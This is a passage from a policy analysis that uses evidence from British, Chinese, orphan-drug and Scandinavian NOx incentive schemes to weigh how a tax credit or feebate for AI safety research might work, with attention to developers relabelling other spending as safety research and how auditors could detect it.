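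Nobody inspected a random sample of claims in those years, so the rate of error and fraud is unknown. The table applies the later rates to the same schemes, assuming that money lost to wrong claims produced no research.

| Extra research per £1 of relief | No wrong claims | At the 2021–22 rates | At the 2023–24 rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-firm scheme | £3.30 | £2.40 | £2.90 |
| Large-firm scheme | £1.90 | £1.80 | £1.80 |
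| Both schemes | £2.30 | £2.00 | £2.20 |

In the worst year, more than a quarter of the money in the small-firm scheme went to wrong claims. Even then, the scheme would have produced more research per pound than the large-firm scheme. Poor administration wasted a lot of money, but it did not cancel the benefit of helping firms that were short of cash.

Uncertainty about how large companies respond to the relief matters much more than their wrong claims. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues assumed an elasticity of 1.4 for large companies rather than measuring it, and this was the lowest value that their results for smaller firms allowed. If the true value were half that, the large-firm scheme would produce only about £1 of research per pound, whereas error and fraud at the 2021–22 rate would reduce its return by less than 10 pence.

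### Moving research from one subject to another

The British relief treats all qualifying research alike. A software company gets the same rate for making a program safer as for making it faster, so the relief gives it no reason to choose one over the other. An AI safety credit is meant to change that choice, and the British evidence can't show whether it would.

Suppose a developer reports $600 million of safety research before a credit begins and $900 million afterwards. It might have added $300 million to its research budget. It might have moved $300 million of staff and computing from capability research, which would add the same amount of safety work and probably slow the race as well. Or it might have relabelled $300 million of existing capability research as safety research. The developer would claim the same credit in all three cases.

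An inspector could tell extra research spending from spending that was moved or relabelled by checking whether the total research budget had grown by more than it otherwise would have. It is harder to tell whether money was really moved or only relabelled, because the total is the same either way. British inspectors rarely face this problem. They have to decide whether work such as a restaurant's new recipe is research at all, whereas an American inspector would have to decide the purpose of a genuine research project.

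## China's high-technology tax break and the relabelling of research

British inspectors found wrong claims by checking companies one at a time. Economists studying a Chinese tax break looked for patterns in the tax returns of hundreds of thousands of firms. They found that the tax break led firms both to do more real research and to relabel other spending as research, often within the same firm, and they estimated the amount of each.

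### A tax cut for crossing a threshold

China's InnoCom programme taxes approved "high-tech enterprises" at 15 percent instead of the standard 25 percent. To qualify, a firm must spend a minimum share of its sales on research. From 2008 the minimum was 6 percent for firms with annual sales below 50 million yuan, 4 percent for those with sales of 50 to 200 million, and 3 percent for larger firms. The lower rate applies to the firm's entire profit, so the threshold is a notch, like the one in ARI's plan.

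A firm with sales of 300 million yuan needs to spend 9 million on research to qualify. If it reports 8 million and earns a profit of 20 million, it pays 5 million in tax. If it relabels 1 million of office costs as research, its profit stays the same but its tax falls to 3 million, a saving of 2 million. If it instead spends another 1 million on real research, its profit falls to 19 million and its tax to 2.85 million. It is still 1.15 million better off than if it had not qualified, even if the research is useless. Once it has reached 9 million, more research brings no further tax cut.

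Under the rules in force since 2016, a firm's research spending over three years must reach a set share of its sales over the same period, with a minimum of 5 percent for the smallest firms, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Measures for the Administration of High-tech Enterprise Accreditation* (2024). At least 10 percent of a firm's employees must work on research or related innovation, and high-tech products must bring in at least 60 percent of its revenue. The firm must also submit a special audit of its research costs. Approval lasts three years, and the authorities can withdraw it and recover the tax.

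### Firms just above the threshold

In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) examined the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. They found that unusually large numbers of firms reported just enough research to qualify, which economists call bunching. Each size group bunched only at its own threshold. Large foreign-owned firms did not bunch before 2008, when they already paid low tax rates, but began to bunch at 3 percent after the government abolished those rates.

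Chen and colleagues measured the response by fitting a smooth curve to the numbers of firms well away from each threshold. They used it to estimate how many firms would have reported each level of research near the threshold without the programme. The table shows how much higher reported research was in 2011 among firms close enough to the threshold to respond. Its last column shows a drop in other costs at the threshold, which helps to reveal relabelling.

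| Annual sales (yuan) | Research needed, as a share of sales | Rise in reported research | Drop in other administrative costs, as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 million | 6% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 50–200 million | 4% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Above 200 million | 3% | 25% | 0.8% |

Between 50 and 64 percent of the large firms that could have joined stayed out, probably because the other requirements were too costly or difficult to meet.

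### How much of the research was real

Bunching alone can't show whether firms did more research or only reported more. Chen and colleagues could check for relabelling because Chinese firms record research as a type of administrative expense, alongside office salaries and business travel. A firm that relabels office costs as research reports lower office costs, which a firm that actually does more research has no particular reason to do. At each threshold, administrative costs other than research dropped sharply. For a firm with sales of 300 million yuan, the drop would be 2.4 million, more than a quarter of the research spending it needs to qualify.

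Chen and colleagues also looked for other kinds of manipulation. Firms did not seem to understate their sales to raise their research share, or to overstate them to qualify for a lower threshold. Costs outside the administrative category did not drop either. Inventing expenses would have been difficult because the tax authority keeps records of invoices between firms and their business partners.

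The drop in administrative costs could still have an innocent explanation. A firm might cut its overheads to pay for research, or start counting research that it had previously overlooked. Firms that join the programme also differ from those that don't, so subtracting the drop from the rise in research would not give a reliable answer. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each firm chooses how much real research to do and how much to relabel. The expected cost of relabelling, which reflects the chance of being caught and the penalty, is

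(*e*^(*ηδ*) − 1)/*η*

per yuan of reported research. Here *δ* is the relabelled share, and *η* measures how quickly the cost rises. They adjusted the model until its simulated firms reproduced the bunching, the drop in administrative costs and the differences in productivity among large firms, which do most of the research. The best fit put *η* at about 6.8, so relabelling 20 percent of reported research is about three times as costly as relabelling 10 percent.

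In the model, relabelling accounts for 24.2 percent of the research reported by firms that responded to the programme. The share ranges from 4.3 percent at the tenth percentile to 42.3 percent at the ninetieth, and is highest among firms with few promising research projects. Real research also rises, by 16.4 percent at the median firm.

The 24.2 percent is a share of all reported research, and relabelling probably makes up a much larger share of the increase. If a firm reports 9 million yuan of research and 24.2 percent is relabelled, about 6.8 million is real. If the programme raised the firm's real research by 16.4 percent, the firm would have spent about 5.9 million without it. Reported research therefore rose by about 3.1 million, of which only about 1 million was real. This calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median. In an earlier draft, Chen, Liu and colleagues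 (2018) estimated that relabelling made up only about 30 percent of the increase, so the evidence for this share is much weaker than the evidence that relabelling occurred.

### Later evidence

No later study gives an estimate comparable to the 24.2 percent. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024), a paper on statistical methods, explains why such estimates are hard to make. Bunching combines real changes in behaviour with changes in reporting, and separating them takes either independent records of misreporting or a model of how firms misreport. Chen and colleagues used a model. When they assumed that a quarter of the drop in administrative costs came from real changes in spending, the estimated cost of relabelling rose slightly, but their other estimates hardly changed.

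*Tax incentives and upward R&D manipulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a separate Chinese tax deduction for research. It compares listed companies' tax savings with their "abnormal" research spending between 2007 and 2018. This can identify companies worth investigating, but it doesn't directly measure relabelling, because unusually high spending may be real.

Evidence from other countries is less direct. *R&D Expenditures, Rents, and Wage Inequality* (Tavakoli, 2024) finds that a research credit in Canada led research-intensive firms to spend much more on research and also raised wages. Reported spending can therefore grow faster than research even without relabelling.

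*Tax Avoidance as an R&D Subsidy* (Boller, Doyle and Suárez Serrato, 2025) examines the closest American example, a 2005 court ruling on employees' stock options. The ruling let multinationals that shared research costs with foreign affiliates charge all of their stock-option costs to the American parent, which increased their tax deductions. As in China, the tax break led to creative accounting but also to more investment in research.

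### What China got for its money

Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling a firm's real research raises its productivity by 9 percent. The programme raised productivity by about 0.8 percent on average among firms near the threshold, including those that didn't join. An analyst who treated all reported research as real would underestimate the return on real research, because relabelled office costs don't make a firm more productive.

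Whether the programme was worthwhile depends on spillovers. Without them, it reduced national welfare by 0.14 percent in the model, mostly because firms spent resources on certification and relabelling. The programme breaks even when spillovers alone would raise each firm's productivity by 6.9 percent if every firm that does research doubled it. Other studies estimate this figure at about 20 percent, which would mean a welfare gain of 0.27 percent. These estimates are for ordinary industrial research, and the spillovers from AI safety work could be larger or smaller.

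A lower tax rate leads to more real research, but it also attracts firms with worse projects and more reason to relabel. Chen and colleagues find that raising the threshold to 6 percent and setting the tax rate at 17 percent would produce a similar increase in real research at a lower cost.

### Why a smooth credit is not always better

Under a smooth credit, every dollar of eligible spending earns the same amount. A company with a 20 percent credit gains $200,000 by relabelling $1 million, whether it already reports $8 million or $80 million. It has no reason to stop at a particular total, so a smooth credit should cause less bunching than a notch.

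A smooth credit still gives companies a reason to relabel. With a notch, relabelling benefits a company only if it lifts the company over the threshold. With a smooth credit, relabelling any amount is profitable as long as the credit is worth more than the expected penalty. The relabelling is also harder to detect, because there is no cluster of companies just above a threshold for auditors to investigate.

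Chen and colleagues simulated an American-style credit that pays only for research spending above what a firm would have done anyway. If nobody relabels other spending as research, the credit costs the government 15 cents after tax for each extra dollar of research. But if a company raises its real research from $100 million to $101 million and 24 percent of what it reports is relabelled, it reports about $133 million and collects a credit on $33 million. The government then pays about $5 million after tax for $1 million of new research.

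With 24 percent relabelling, the simulated credit was less cost-effective than InnoCom. Chen and colleagues argue that this can happen because a credit is open to every company, while a programme with a high threshold has fewer participants, so the government can examine each one more closely. If auditors could keep relabelling below about 14 percent, the credit would be the cheaper policy.

That argument for a notch is weak for AI safety, because the government could audit every frontier developer without a threshold to limit the number of claims. A smooth credit with close audits would avoid the jump in benefit and still make relabelling risky. If Congress opened the credit to every company that adapts or sells AI models, auditors would again be spread too thin.

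### Looking for relabelling at an AI developer

The bunching test needs thousands of companies, so it wouldn't work for frontier developers. An auditor could still use the rest of the method, which is to check whether other costs fell when reported safety research spending rose. The table lists accounts from which developers could move costs.

| Account | What a developer might relabel | What an auditor would need |
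|---|---|---|
| Product testing | Routine checks before a release | Test plans and results from earlier models |
| Trust and safety | Pay of staff who enforce the rules for users | Job descriptions and records of the cases they handled |
| Legal compliance | Tests and reports that the law already requires | Regulatory filings and the legal advice behind them |
| General security | Protection of offices, laptops and customer data | A list of systems that hold model weights, and suppliers' invoices |
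| Inference compute (processing power for running trained models) | Answers and content filtering for paying customers | Logs of which model ran, for whom and on which project |

Rapid growth can hide the movement of costs from one account to another. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on safety research and $200 million on product testing in the year before a credit begins. A year later the company has doubled in size, and the two accounts stand at $260 million and $340 million. An auditor looking for a fall in either account would find none. But if each had doubled, they would stand at $200 million and $400 million, so safety research is $60 million higher than expected and product testing is $60 million lower. The developer may have changed its priorities or automated some of its testing, but the matching amounts would justify a closer look at individual projects.

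Headcounts can also help auditors detect relabelling. The French research institute IPP uses employment records to see how firms' workforces, including their engineers, change after the firms first claim France's research credit. An American auditor could check whether a developer that reports twice as much safety research has hired more safety researchers, moved people from other teams or used more computing for experiments. If the same people are doing the same work under a new department name, the increase is probably just relabelling.

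Shared staff make relabelling harder to detect at AI developers than at Chinese manufacturers. Office salaries and business travel are usually distinct from laboratory work, but an AI engineer may work on safety and product quality on the same day. Suppose an engineer costs $2 million a year and spends 30 percent of their time on safety. If the developer reports 60 percent, it claims an extra $600,000 of research, which is worth $150,000 under a 25 percent credit. Auditors would have no supplier's invoice to check the claim against. According to Bloomberg Government, auditors of the existing research credit may already ask companies how highly paid employees divide their time among projects.

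Computing use is also hard to divide when one training run serves both safety and usefulness. The logs would record how many chips the developer used and for how long, but not how much of that time was for safety. There may be no correct division, so the law would need a fixed rule, such as excluding any run that produces a model for sale.

Better records would help with the rest. The IRS's new project-by-project questions are compulsory for tax years beginning after 2025, according to Accounting Today. CLA's *The R&D Tax Credit and Deduction* says they cover what the company hoped to discover and which alternatives it evaluated. China's separate research deduction requires companies to open a special account when each project starts, according to International Tax Review's *China*. A safety credit could adopt both rules and require accounts for the three years before a developer's first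 claim. Without those earlier accounts, an auditor couldn't tell which costs the developer had relabelled as safety research.

Close auditing may also deter honest claims, as it may have done in Britain. *Tax enforcement and R&D credits* (Cowx, 2025) studies the same trade-off in the American research credit. For a safety credit, advance assurance on how to divide shared staff and computing would reduce the risk of deterring honest claims.

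## The Orphan Drug Act as a model for safety subsidies

An outside agency can prevent some disputes over relabelling by deciding in advance which work qualifies for a subsidy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this under the Orphan Drug Act, a 1983 law that encourages companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. Advocates of an AI safety credit cite this precedent more than any other, and Arbel calls it a blueprint.

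### What the law offers

Developing a drug is expensive even when few people will take it, so a drug for a rare disease may never earn back its cost. *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization* (Yin, 2006) reports that companies brought only ten drugs for rare diseases to the American market in the decade before the Orphan Drug Act. Some companies left promising drugs undeveloped, or "orphaned", because they couldn't patent them or because trials would have cost too much relative to likely sales.

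The Act originally gave companies a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials. It also bars the FDA for seven years from approving a competitor's version of the drug for the same disease. The Scientist's *The Orphan Drug Act Turns 25* lists the other benefits as research grants, advice on designing trials and a waiver of the application fee, worth $1 million in 2008. Congress made the credit permanent in 1997, according to the FDA's *Tax Credit for Testing Expenses for Drugs for Rare Diseases or Conditions*, but cut it to 25 percent starting in 2018.

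To get these benefits, a company asks the FDA to designate its drug as an orphan drug, usually by showing that the disease affects fewer than 200,000 Americans. The credit covers only trial costs between designation and approval. It excludes most foreign trials and any trial that someone else pays for (Yang 2022, *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction and the Orphan*). Like the research credit, it is a general business credit, so a company that owes no tax has to wait to use it.

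Congress added the 200,000-patient threshold in 1984, a year after passing the Orphan Drug Act. The original 1983 law required a company to show that its drug would be unprofitable, which was so difficult and expensive that hardly any companies responded. That test came closer to establishing whether a company would have developed the drug anyway, which is what a government wants to know. The patient count is a crude substitute, but an official can check it. A purpose test for AI safety research could fail as the 1983 rule did.

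### Designations, approvals and cost

The FDA had designated 1,228 orphan drugs by June 2003. Companies were requesting about 200 designations a year by the Act's 25th anniversary, and they requested 568 in 2016, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Approvals are much rarer. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Rare Diseases and Orphan Drugs Lift Pharma Innovation* (2010) counted 357 approved orphan drugs by the middle of that year, and RAPS reports that 451 had been approved for 590 uses by the end of 2016.

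The credit's cost grew much faster than the government had expected. Yin's 2006 paper cites a federal forecast of nearly $1 billion over ten years. By 2017 the Treasury expected the credit to cost $2.3 billion that year and more than $15 billion a year by 2027. That forecast totaled $75 billion through 2027, according to KEI, a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines.

Congress's own estimates were lower. Abolishing the credit would have raised $54 billion over ten years, according to FDAnews' *House Tax Reform Bill Axes Orphan Drug Research Tax Credit*, and RAPS reports that cutting the rate to 25 percent was expected to save $32.5 billion. The difference suggests that the remaining credit would cost about $21 billion over the decade. The cost of such a credit depends on how much companies claim as well as on the rate Congress sets.

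### How many trials the Act caused

Research on other diseases was also growing, so the number of approvals doesn't show what the Act caused. Yin compared 1,023 rare diseases with 148 uncommon diseases that had too many patients to qualify. He took the diseases from a list that a patient organisation published soon after the Act passed, so companies could not have invented new diseases to get onto it. He used trade publications to count new clinical trials for each disease from 1981 to 1994.

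| | New trials per year, 1981–83 | New trials per year, 1984–94 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases | 11 | 72 | 6.4 times |
| Diseases too common to qualify | 19 | 70 | 3.6 times |

If trials for rare diseases had grown only as fast as trials for the other group, there would have been about 41 a year after 1983, but the actual number was 76 percent higher. Using a statistical model, Yin estimates the effect at 68 percent on average and 182 percent in the first three years. Some of that growth might have happened without the Act, since trials for rare diseases had already risen from 7 to 16 between 1981 and 1983, while trials for the other group rose from 15 to 24.

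Yin also studied six diseases that lost orphan status after their patient numbers passed 200,000. The number of new trials for them fell by about 30 percent. This makes it more likely that the Act's benefits caused the earlier increase, although six diseases is a small sample.

For the rarest diseases, those with fewer than 100,000 patients, trials roughly doubled at first and then fell back, probably because companies finished developing drugs they had already shelved. The increase was larger and lasted longer for diseases with 100,000 to 200,000 patients, but Yin's sample included only nine of these. Yin argues in the published version, *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (2008), that a tax credit has a limited effect in small markets because it reduces costs without adding revenue.

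Suppose the trials for a drug cost $100 million and the company expects to earn $60 million from it after other costs. A 50 percent credit makes the drug worth developing, but a 25 percent credit doesn't. If the company expects only $10 million, neither rate is enough. An AI developer considering a large safety project that would bring it almost no revenue is in the same position.

### What happened when Congress halved the credit

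Yin's results don't isolate the effect of the tax credit, because companies gained or lost it together with the Act's other benefits. He treats exclusivity as unimportant because most orphan drugs have patents, but an executive at Amicus, which develops drugs for rare diseases, told BioCentury (2024) that exclusivity was the Act's most powerful incentive. The 2018 cut to the credit is a better test of its effect because companies kept their seven years of exclusivity.

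The industry had warned that the credit was essential. In a 2015 paper, a patient organisation and BIO, the biotechnology trade association, estimated that companies would have produced a third fewer orphan drugs without it. After Congress decided to cut the credit instead of abolishing it, BioCentury's *Not so bad* reported that drug developers and policy scholars expected little effect on investment. Exclusivity remained, and companies could still charge high prices.

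Yang's master's thesis compares trials for rare and common cancers. New trials for rare cancers rose 22 percent, from an average of 696 a year in 2010–2017 to 849 in 2018–2019, while those for common cancers rose 20 percent. New trials peaked in 2017 for both groups, and by 2019 they had fallen 4 percent for rare cancers and 6 percent for common ones. Among trials funded only by companies, which had the most to lose from the cut to the tax credit, the increases were 38 percent for rare cancers and 23 percent for common ones.

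After adjusting for differences between the trials, Yang estimates that the cut led to 2.45 fewer trials per drug candidate. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 7.61 fewer to 2.72 more, so the study can't show whether the cut had any effect. Two years may also be too short to see an effect, because companies plan trials well in advance.

Some trials in Yang's comparison group probably lost part of their credit too, which would hide some of the effect. A drug for a common cancer can still qualify as an orphan if it treats a small group of patients. *Biomarker-Defined Subsets of Common Diseases* gives the example of lung cancer patients with a mutation in the ALK gene.

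The evidence makes a collapse in research unlikely, but it can't rule out a smaller loss. This matters for AI because ARI's proposed credit has the same 25 percent rate as today's orphan credit, while most of the record that advocates admire comes from the years when the rate was 50 percent.

### Salami slicing and profitable orphans

A company with a drug for a common disease can apply for orphan status for a small group of patients. Once the FDA approves the drug for that group, doctors can prescribe it to anyone with the disease. Critics call this salami slicing. Yin's example is Spheramine, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, which is too common to qualify. Its developer obtained orphan status for late-stage patients only, although Yin does not establish that the company was gaming the law.

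Companies can also have good medical reasons to test a drug in a narrow group, since it may work only in patients with a particular mutation. Yin therefore looked for patterns that gaming would produce but better medicine would not. A company can't advertise a drug for unapproved uses, so it loses more sales by slicing a very common disease. Slicing should be most profitable for diseases just above the threshold. Yin found that after 1983, trials for narrow groups grew much faster for diseases with 200,000 to 500,000 patients than for more common ones.

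When a disease lost its orphan status, trials for narrow subgroups of its patients nearly quadrupled. Doctors also prescribed orphan drugs approved for subgroups of patients with common diseases more than three times as often as other orphan drugs approved for the same number of patients.

Yin's 2006 draft estimates that at least 25 percent of the trials caused by the Act were for artificially narrow disease categories, and that at least 10 percent were relabelled trials that would have happened anyway. *R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine* (Yin 2009) gives a lower published estimate of relabelling. It finds that drugs for narrow patient groups made up half of the response to the Act, but that only a tenth of this work would have happened without it. Relabelling was therefore about 5 percent of the total response, a far smaller share than in China. The FDA's review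 of each application may help explain the difference.

The other main complaint is that the public subsidises drugs that become very profitable. Orphan drug sales reached $36.1 billion in 2016, according to LAist's *House Republicans Aim to Eliminate Tax Credits for Orphan Drugs*. Families USA (2025), a consumer health group, reports gross profit margins above 80 percent. The industry replies in BIO's *What happened with the Orphan Drug Tax Credit* (2021) that the credit matters most to small companies that work only on rare diseases, and that 95 percent of these diseases still have no treatment.

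Both sides can be right, because the government pays the credit before anyone knows which drugs will be very profitable. *The US Orphan Drug Act* therefore suggests that companies should repay subsidies for profitable drugs. Yin suggests charging a fee once sales for unapproved uses pass a certain level, though he warns that this could discourage companies from finding new uses for a drug. Japan tries to prevent the problem earlier by requiring proof that a new orphan drug works better than existing ones, according to the Christensen Institute.

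A repayment rule could also suit AI safety. Under such a rule, a developer could have received support for early research on learning from human feedback and repaid it once the method helped to sell chatbots. But the amount to repay would be hard to calculate, because a training method contributes to the revenue of a whole model, while a drug has its own sales figures.

### Vouchers for successful drugs

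Congress also offers a reward that depends on success: a company can receive a priority review voucher if it wins approval for a new drug for certain tropical or rare childhood diseases. According to the law firm WSGR, vouchers cut the FDA's review of a later drug from ten months to about six, and companies sell them for more than $100 million. Zevra Therapeutics announced the sale of one for $150 million in February 2025. At that price, the buyer must expect each month of earlier sales to be worth at least $37.5 million.

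Companies can sell vouchers, so a company that owes no tax and might wait years to use a credit can still get cash. The Treasury doesn't pay for vouchers directly, but the FDA has to review the buyer's drug faster, even if that drug isn't a major medical advance.

The voucher programme for childhood diseases lapsed in December 2024. Congress revived it on 3 February 2026, and the FDA can now issue vouchers until 30 September 2029, according to Akin's *Congress Rallies to Extend Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program* (2026). Fierce Pharma's *FDA’s rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill* (2026) reports that companies have received 63 of these vouchers for drugs against 47 diseases. These numbers don't show how many of these drugs would have been developed without the vouchers. The new law requires the Government Accountability Office,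 which audits federal programmes, to study whether the vouchers work.

AI has no obvious equivalent. American developers don't need government approval to release a model, so there is no waiting time to shorten. If Congress introduced an approval process, a voucher would reward safety work by letting some developer release another powerful model sooner, and in Gan's racing model, a faster race makes a catastrophe more likely.

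### What AI safety lacks

The easiest part of the Act to copy is certification by an outside agency. Congress could ask NIST to approve safety projects before developers claim tax credits for them. But the FDA can check an estimate of how many people have a disease, while NIST would have no comparable number for a safety project.

The FDA also has an easier job because a clinical trial tests a particular drug on particular patients. A company that uses salami slicing misrepresents who will eventually use the drug, but the trial is real. An AI developer could misrepresent both the purpose of a project and how much staff time and computing went into it.

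The approval requirement is a bigger difference between drug research and AI safety research. Before a company can sell a drug, it must convince the FDA that the drug is safe and effective. Even with a 50 percent credit, a company that tests a useless drug therefore loses its own share of the cost, so it has good reason to choose carefully. Narotzki notes that drug research has clear regulatory endpoints, while investment in AI safety remains difficult to measure. A developer could collect a safety credit for years without anyone establishing whether its research had made a model safer.

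The most important difference between orphan drugs and AI safety research is that the drugs have a paying market. Sales of orphan drugs in 2016 were almost 16 times the projected cost of the orphan drug tax credit in 2017. Patients and insurers provide that money, and exclusivity helps companies keep prices high. No comparable group of customers pays for research that makes a rare AI catastrophe slightly less likely.

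Giving developers exclusive rights to safety methods would be a poor way to create such a market, because the public benefits most when rivals adopt the methods too. For drugs, KEI proposes replacing the credit and exclusivity with subsidies for trials and large cash rewards for medicines that reach the market. This approach would suit AI safety better, since developers could earn a reward and still share the method. But the government would need a way to tell whether a method had succeeded.

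### Did the credit redirect money or provide it?

Arbel argues that the orphan credit changed where drug companies spent their next dollar, and that a safety credit would do the same for rich AI developers. In his view, the orphan credit "did not solve a financing problem", because drug companies already had plenty of money.

Yin's results partly support this. When diseases lost orphan status, companies ran fewer trials for them and more for narrow groups of patients who still qualified. The Act clearly influenced where companies spent money. But Yin's main comparison can't show whether the extra trials for rare diseases used new money or money taken from other diseases. Either would widen the gap between rare and other diseases, and Yin acknowledges that taking money from other diseases would make his estimate too high.

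Financing mattered too, at least for small companies. Gorry and Useche (2018), in *Orphan Drug Designations as Valuable Intangible Assets for IPO Investors*, find that orphan designations helped companies attract investors when they went public, more than patent applications did. For large companies, the credit probably mattered little. Yang cites a congressional report that put it at 0.3 percent of research spending in the early 1990s, and a 2018 government audit that found some companies chose which diseases to work on without regard to the Act's incentives.

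Arbel is probably right that large drug companies weren't short of money, but that doesn't show the credit redirected them toward rare diseases. The Act also offered them years of protected sales at high prices, and after Congress halved the credit, trials for rare cancers held up about as well as trials for common ones. A safety credit without a paying market would give frontier developers a much weaker reason to change their plans than drug companies had.

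Small companies that test AI models from outside are more like the biotechnology firms that Gorry and Useche studied. If NIST designated their most promising projects, investors might be more willing to fund them, even if the companies owed no tax and so could not yet use a credit.

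## Sweden's refunded pollution charge and a feebate for AI risk

The American, British and Chinese tax breaks reward companies for spending money, and taxpayers pay for them. A feebate instead charges companies for the harm or risk they create and returns the money to those that create less of it. If the fees cover the refunds, the government pays nothing. Sweden has run a scheme like this for air pollution since 1992.

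### How the Swedish charge works

Burning fuel produces nitrogen oxides (NOx), which pollute the air and acidify lakes. Swedish power stations, paper mills, waste incinerators and some other plants pay a fee for every kilogram of NOx that their large boilers emit. The fee began at 40 kronor (about $5 at the time) and has been 50 kronor since 2008. The government keeps about 2 percent of the revenue to run the scheme and returns the rest to the same plants in proportion to the useful energy they produce.

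In 2024 the refund was 8.61 kronor per megawatt-hour, according to *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), the annual report on the charge by Naturvårdsverket, the Swedish environmental agency. The owner of a boiler that produced 100,000 megawatt-hours therefore received 861,000 kronor. If the boiler emitted 10 tons of NOx, the owner paid 500,000 kronor in fees and gained 361,000 overall. If it emitted 30 tons, the owner paid 1.5 million and lost 639,000. Across the scheme that year, refunds exceeded fees for 113 boilers and fell short for 302. Coria and Mohlin (2017) describe the policy as both a carrot and a stick.

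Sweden refunded the money for two reasons. First, measuring emissions was too expensive for small plants, so the charge covered only large ones, and an ordinary tax on those alone would have encouraged companies to build small plants. Second, industry would have fought a tax, and Sterner and Höglund (2000) judge in *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments* that one this large would not have been politically feasible.

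France set its 1990 NOx charge at about 1 percent of the Swedish level to protect its industry's competitiveness, and it did not require continuous measurement. The charge had no measurable effect on emissions, according to research cited in *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2010).

### How far emissions fell, and why

Between 1992 and 2007, emissions per gigawatt-hour of useful energy fell by half, from 407 to 205 kilograms. Most of the fall came in the first few years. By 2024 the figure was 176 kilograms, but Naturvårdsverket says progress has stalled since the 2010s. Inflation may be part of the reason, because the fee has not risen since 2008.

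Total emissions fell much less. They stayed at about 15,000 tons a year until 2007, while the plants' energy output rose by 77 percent, partly because the government brought smaller plants into the scheme. In 2024 they were about 11,500 tons.

Some of the improvement came from emission limits, which Sweden had already begun to set for individual plants in 1988. The environmental agency estimated in 1997 that plants had cut emissions by about 18,600 tons through new equipment and better tuning, and that the limits alone would have achieved about 6,000. On those figures, the charge accounts for roughly two thirds of the reduction. Sterner and Höglund suspect that its share was larger, because most plants were emitting well below their legal limits.

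The best evidence that the charge worked is that smaller plants' emission rates began to fall as soon as they entered the scheme in 1996 and 1997. When they joined, their rates were similar to those of the original plants in 1992. A general improvement in technology would probably have lowered their rates before they joined. Weaker evidence comes from industrial processes outside the scheme, whose emissions have fallen by about 18 percent since 1990, while emissions from industrial combustion have halved.

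Plants didn't all respond as economists would predict. A company that minimises its costs should keep cutting emissions until preventing another kilogram costs as much as the fee. On that basis, pulp and paper mills should have reached about 250 kilograms per gigawatt-hour by 1996, but they emitted 336. Energy companies emitted slightly less than predicted. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner suggest that managers of paper mills had more pressing concerns than their boilers, while many energy companies were publicly owned and had environmental goals.

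### What continuous measurement contributed

Plants have to measure their emissions continuously. The measurements determine the bill, and they also show engineers which adjustments reduce NOx. Engineers can't tell without the readings, because the amount a boiler produces depends on its temperature, air supply and many other settings. About a third of the reductions between 1992 and 1996 cost little or nothing, because plants achieved them by tuning existing equipment.

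Measurement made up about 20 percent of the scheme's total cost. Another 23 percent came from higher emissions of other pollutants, such as carbon monoxide and ammonia. Some ways of reducing NOx increase these emissions, and the plants paid no fee for them. An AI charge could have a similar effect if it covered only some dangers. For example, a developer charged only for the risk of biological misuse might move staff to that problem from work on keeping models under human control.

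A plant that fails to measure properly must replace the missing readings with a deliberately high calculated figure. The boiler with the highest reported emission rate in 2024 had used this figure all year. The rule gives plants a reason to keep their instruments working, and the agency doesn't have to prove how much an unmeasured boiler emitted.

### Norway pays for cleaner equipment

Norway introduced a tax on NOx in 2007. Much of the NOx came from ships and fishing boats, whose emissions were impractical to measure continuously, and no single measure of output suited all of them. Under agreements between the government and business organisations, companies can avoid the tax by paying a lower fee into the NOx Fund. The Fund uses the money to help its members buy cleaner engines, catalytic converters and similar equipment.

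Emissions from the companies liable for the tax fell from about 160,000 tons in 2007 to about 90,000 in 2022, according to *Evaluering av fritak for betaling av NOx-avgift* (2024), by the Norwegian consultancy Menon. Menon credits the agreements with much of the fall, but estimates that they cost the government about 2 billion kroner a year in lost tax. Menon estimated the effect on emissions by comparing the agreements with having no policy. The full tax would also have reduced emissions, so the gain from choosing the Fund over the tax was smaller, and could have been negative.

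The Fund's fee can be low because companies save in two ways when they install equipment: they pay less in fees and the Fund covers part of the price. If the fee is *t* per kilogram and the Fund pays a share *ρ* of the cost, a company will install equipment that costs up to

*t*/(1 − *ρ*)

per kilogram prevented. The fee for ships was originally 4 kroner, about 27 percent of the tax. With the Fund paying 73 percent of the cost, that fee would give a shipowner as much reason to buy a catalytic converter as the full tax.

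But the owner would have much less reason to reduce emissions in any other way. Suppose preventing a kilogram of emissions costs 10 kroner with a converter and 8 kroner by making fewer trips. If the Fund pays 70 percent of the converter's price, the owner pays 3 kroner per kilogram, which is less than the fee of 4 kroner, and so buys the converter. The owner won't make fewer trips, because that saves only the fee and the Fund doesn't pay for lost business. Society therefore pays 10 kroner per kilogram instead of 8.

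Sweden's refund has a related weakness, because it rewards producing energy more cleanly but gives an average plant almost no reason to produce less. An average boiler that cut its production by one megawatt-hour in 2024 would have saved about 8.80 kronor in fees but lost 8.61 in refunds. This mattered little in Sweden, since Sterner and Höglund estimate that even an ordinary tax would have reduced output by only 2 to 3 percent.

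The choice of refund also affects who supports the policy. Plants that are already clean do best when the refund depends on output, while dirty plants about to replace their equipment prefer a refund that depends on spending. Norwegian industry values its arrangement enough to defend the tax. In April 2026, the government opened a consultation, *Avvikle eller videreføre avgift på NOX*, on whether to abolish it. The employers' organisation Norsk Industri responded in *Kvittering på innsendt svar på Høring om avvikling eller videreføring av NOx-avgiften* (2026) that the tax should stay until 2030 if the agreement with industry continues through 2029. Without the tax, companies would have little reason to keep paying into the Fund.

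### France's rebates for cleaner cars

In 2008 France introduced a feebate on new cars, known as the bonus-malus. Buyers of cleaner cars received up to €1,000, while buyers of the most polluting ones paid a €2,600 charge. Many buyers switched to models that earned a rebate, but D'Haultfœuille, Givord and Boutin (2013) estimate in *The Environmental Effect of Green Taxation* that the policy increased carbon dioxide emissions.

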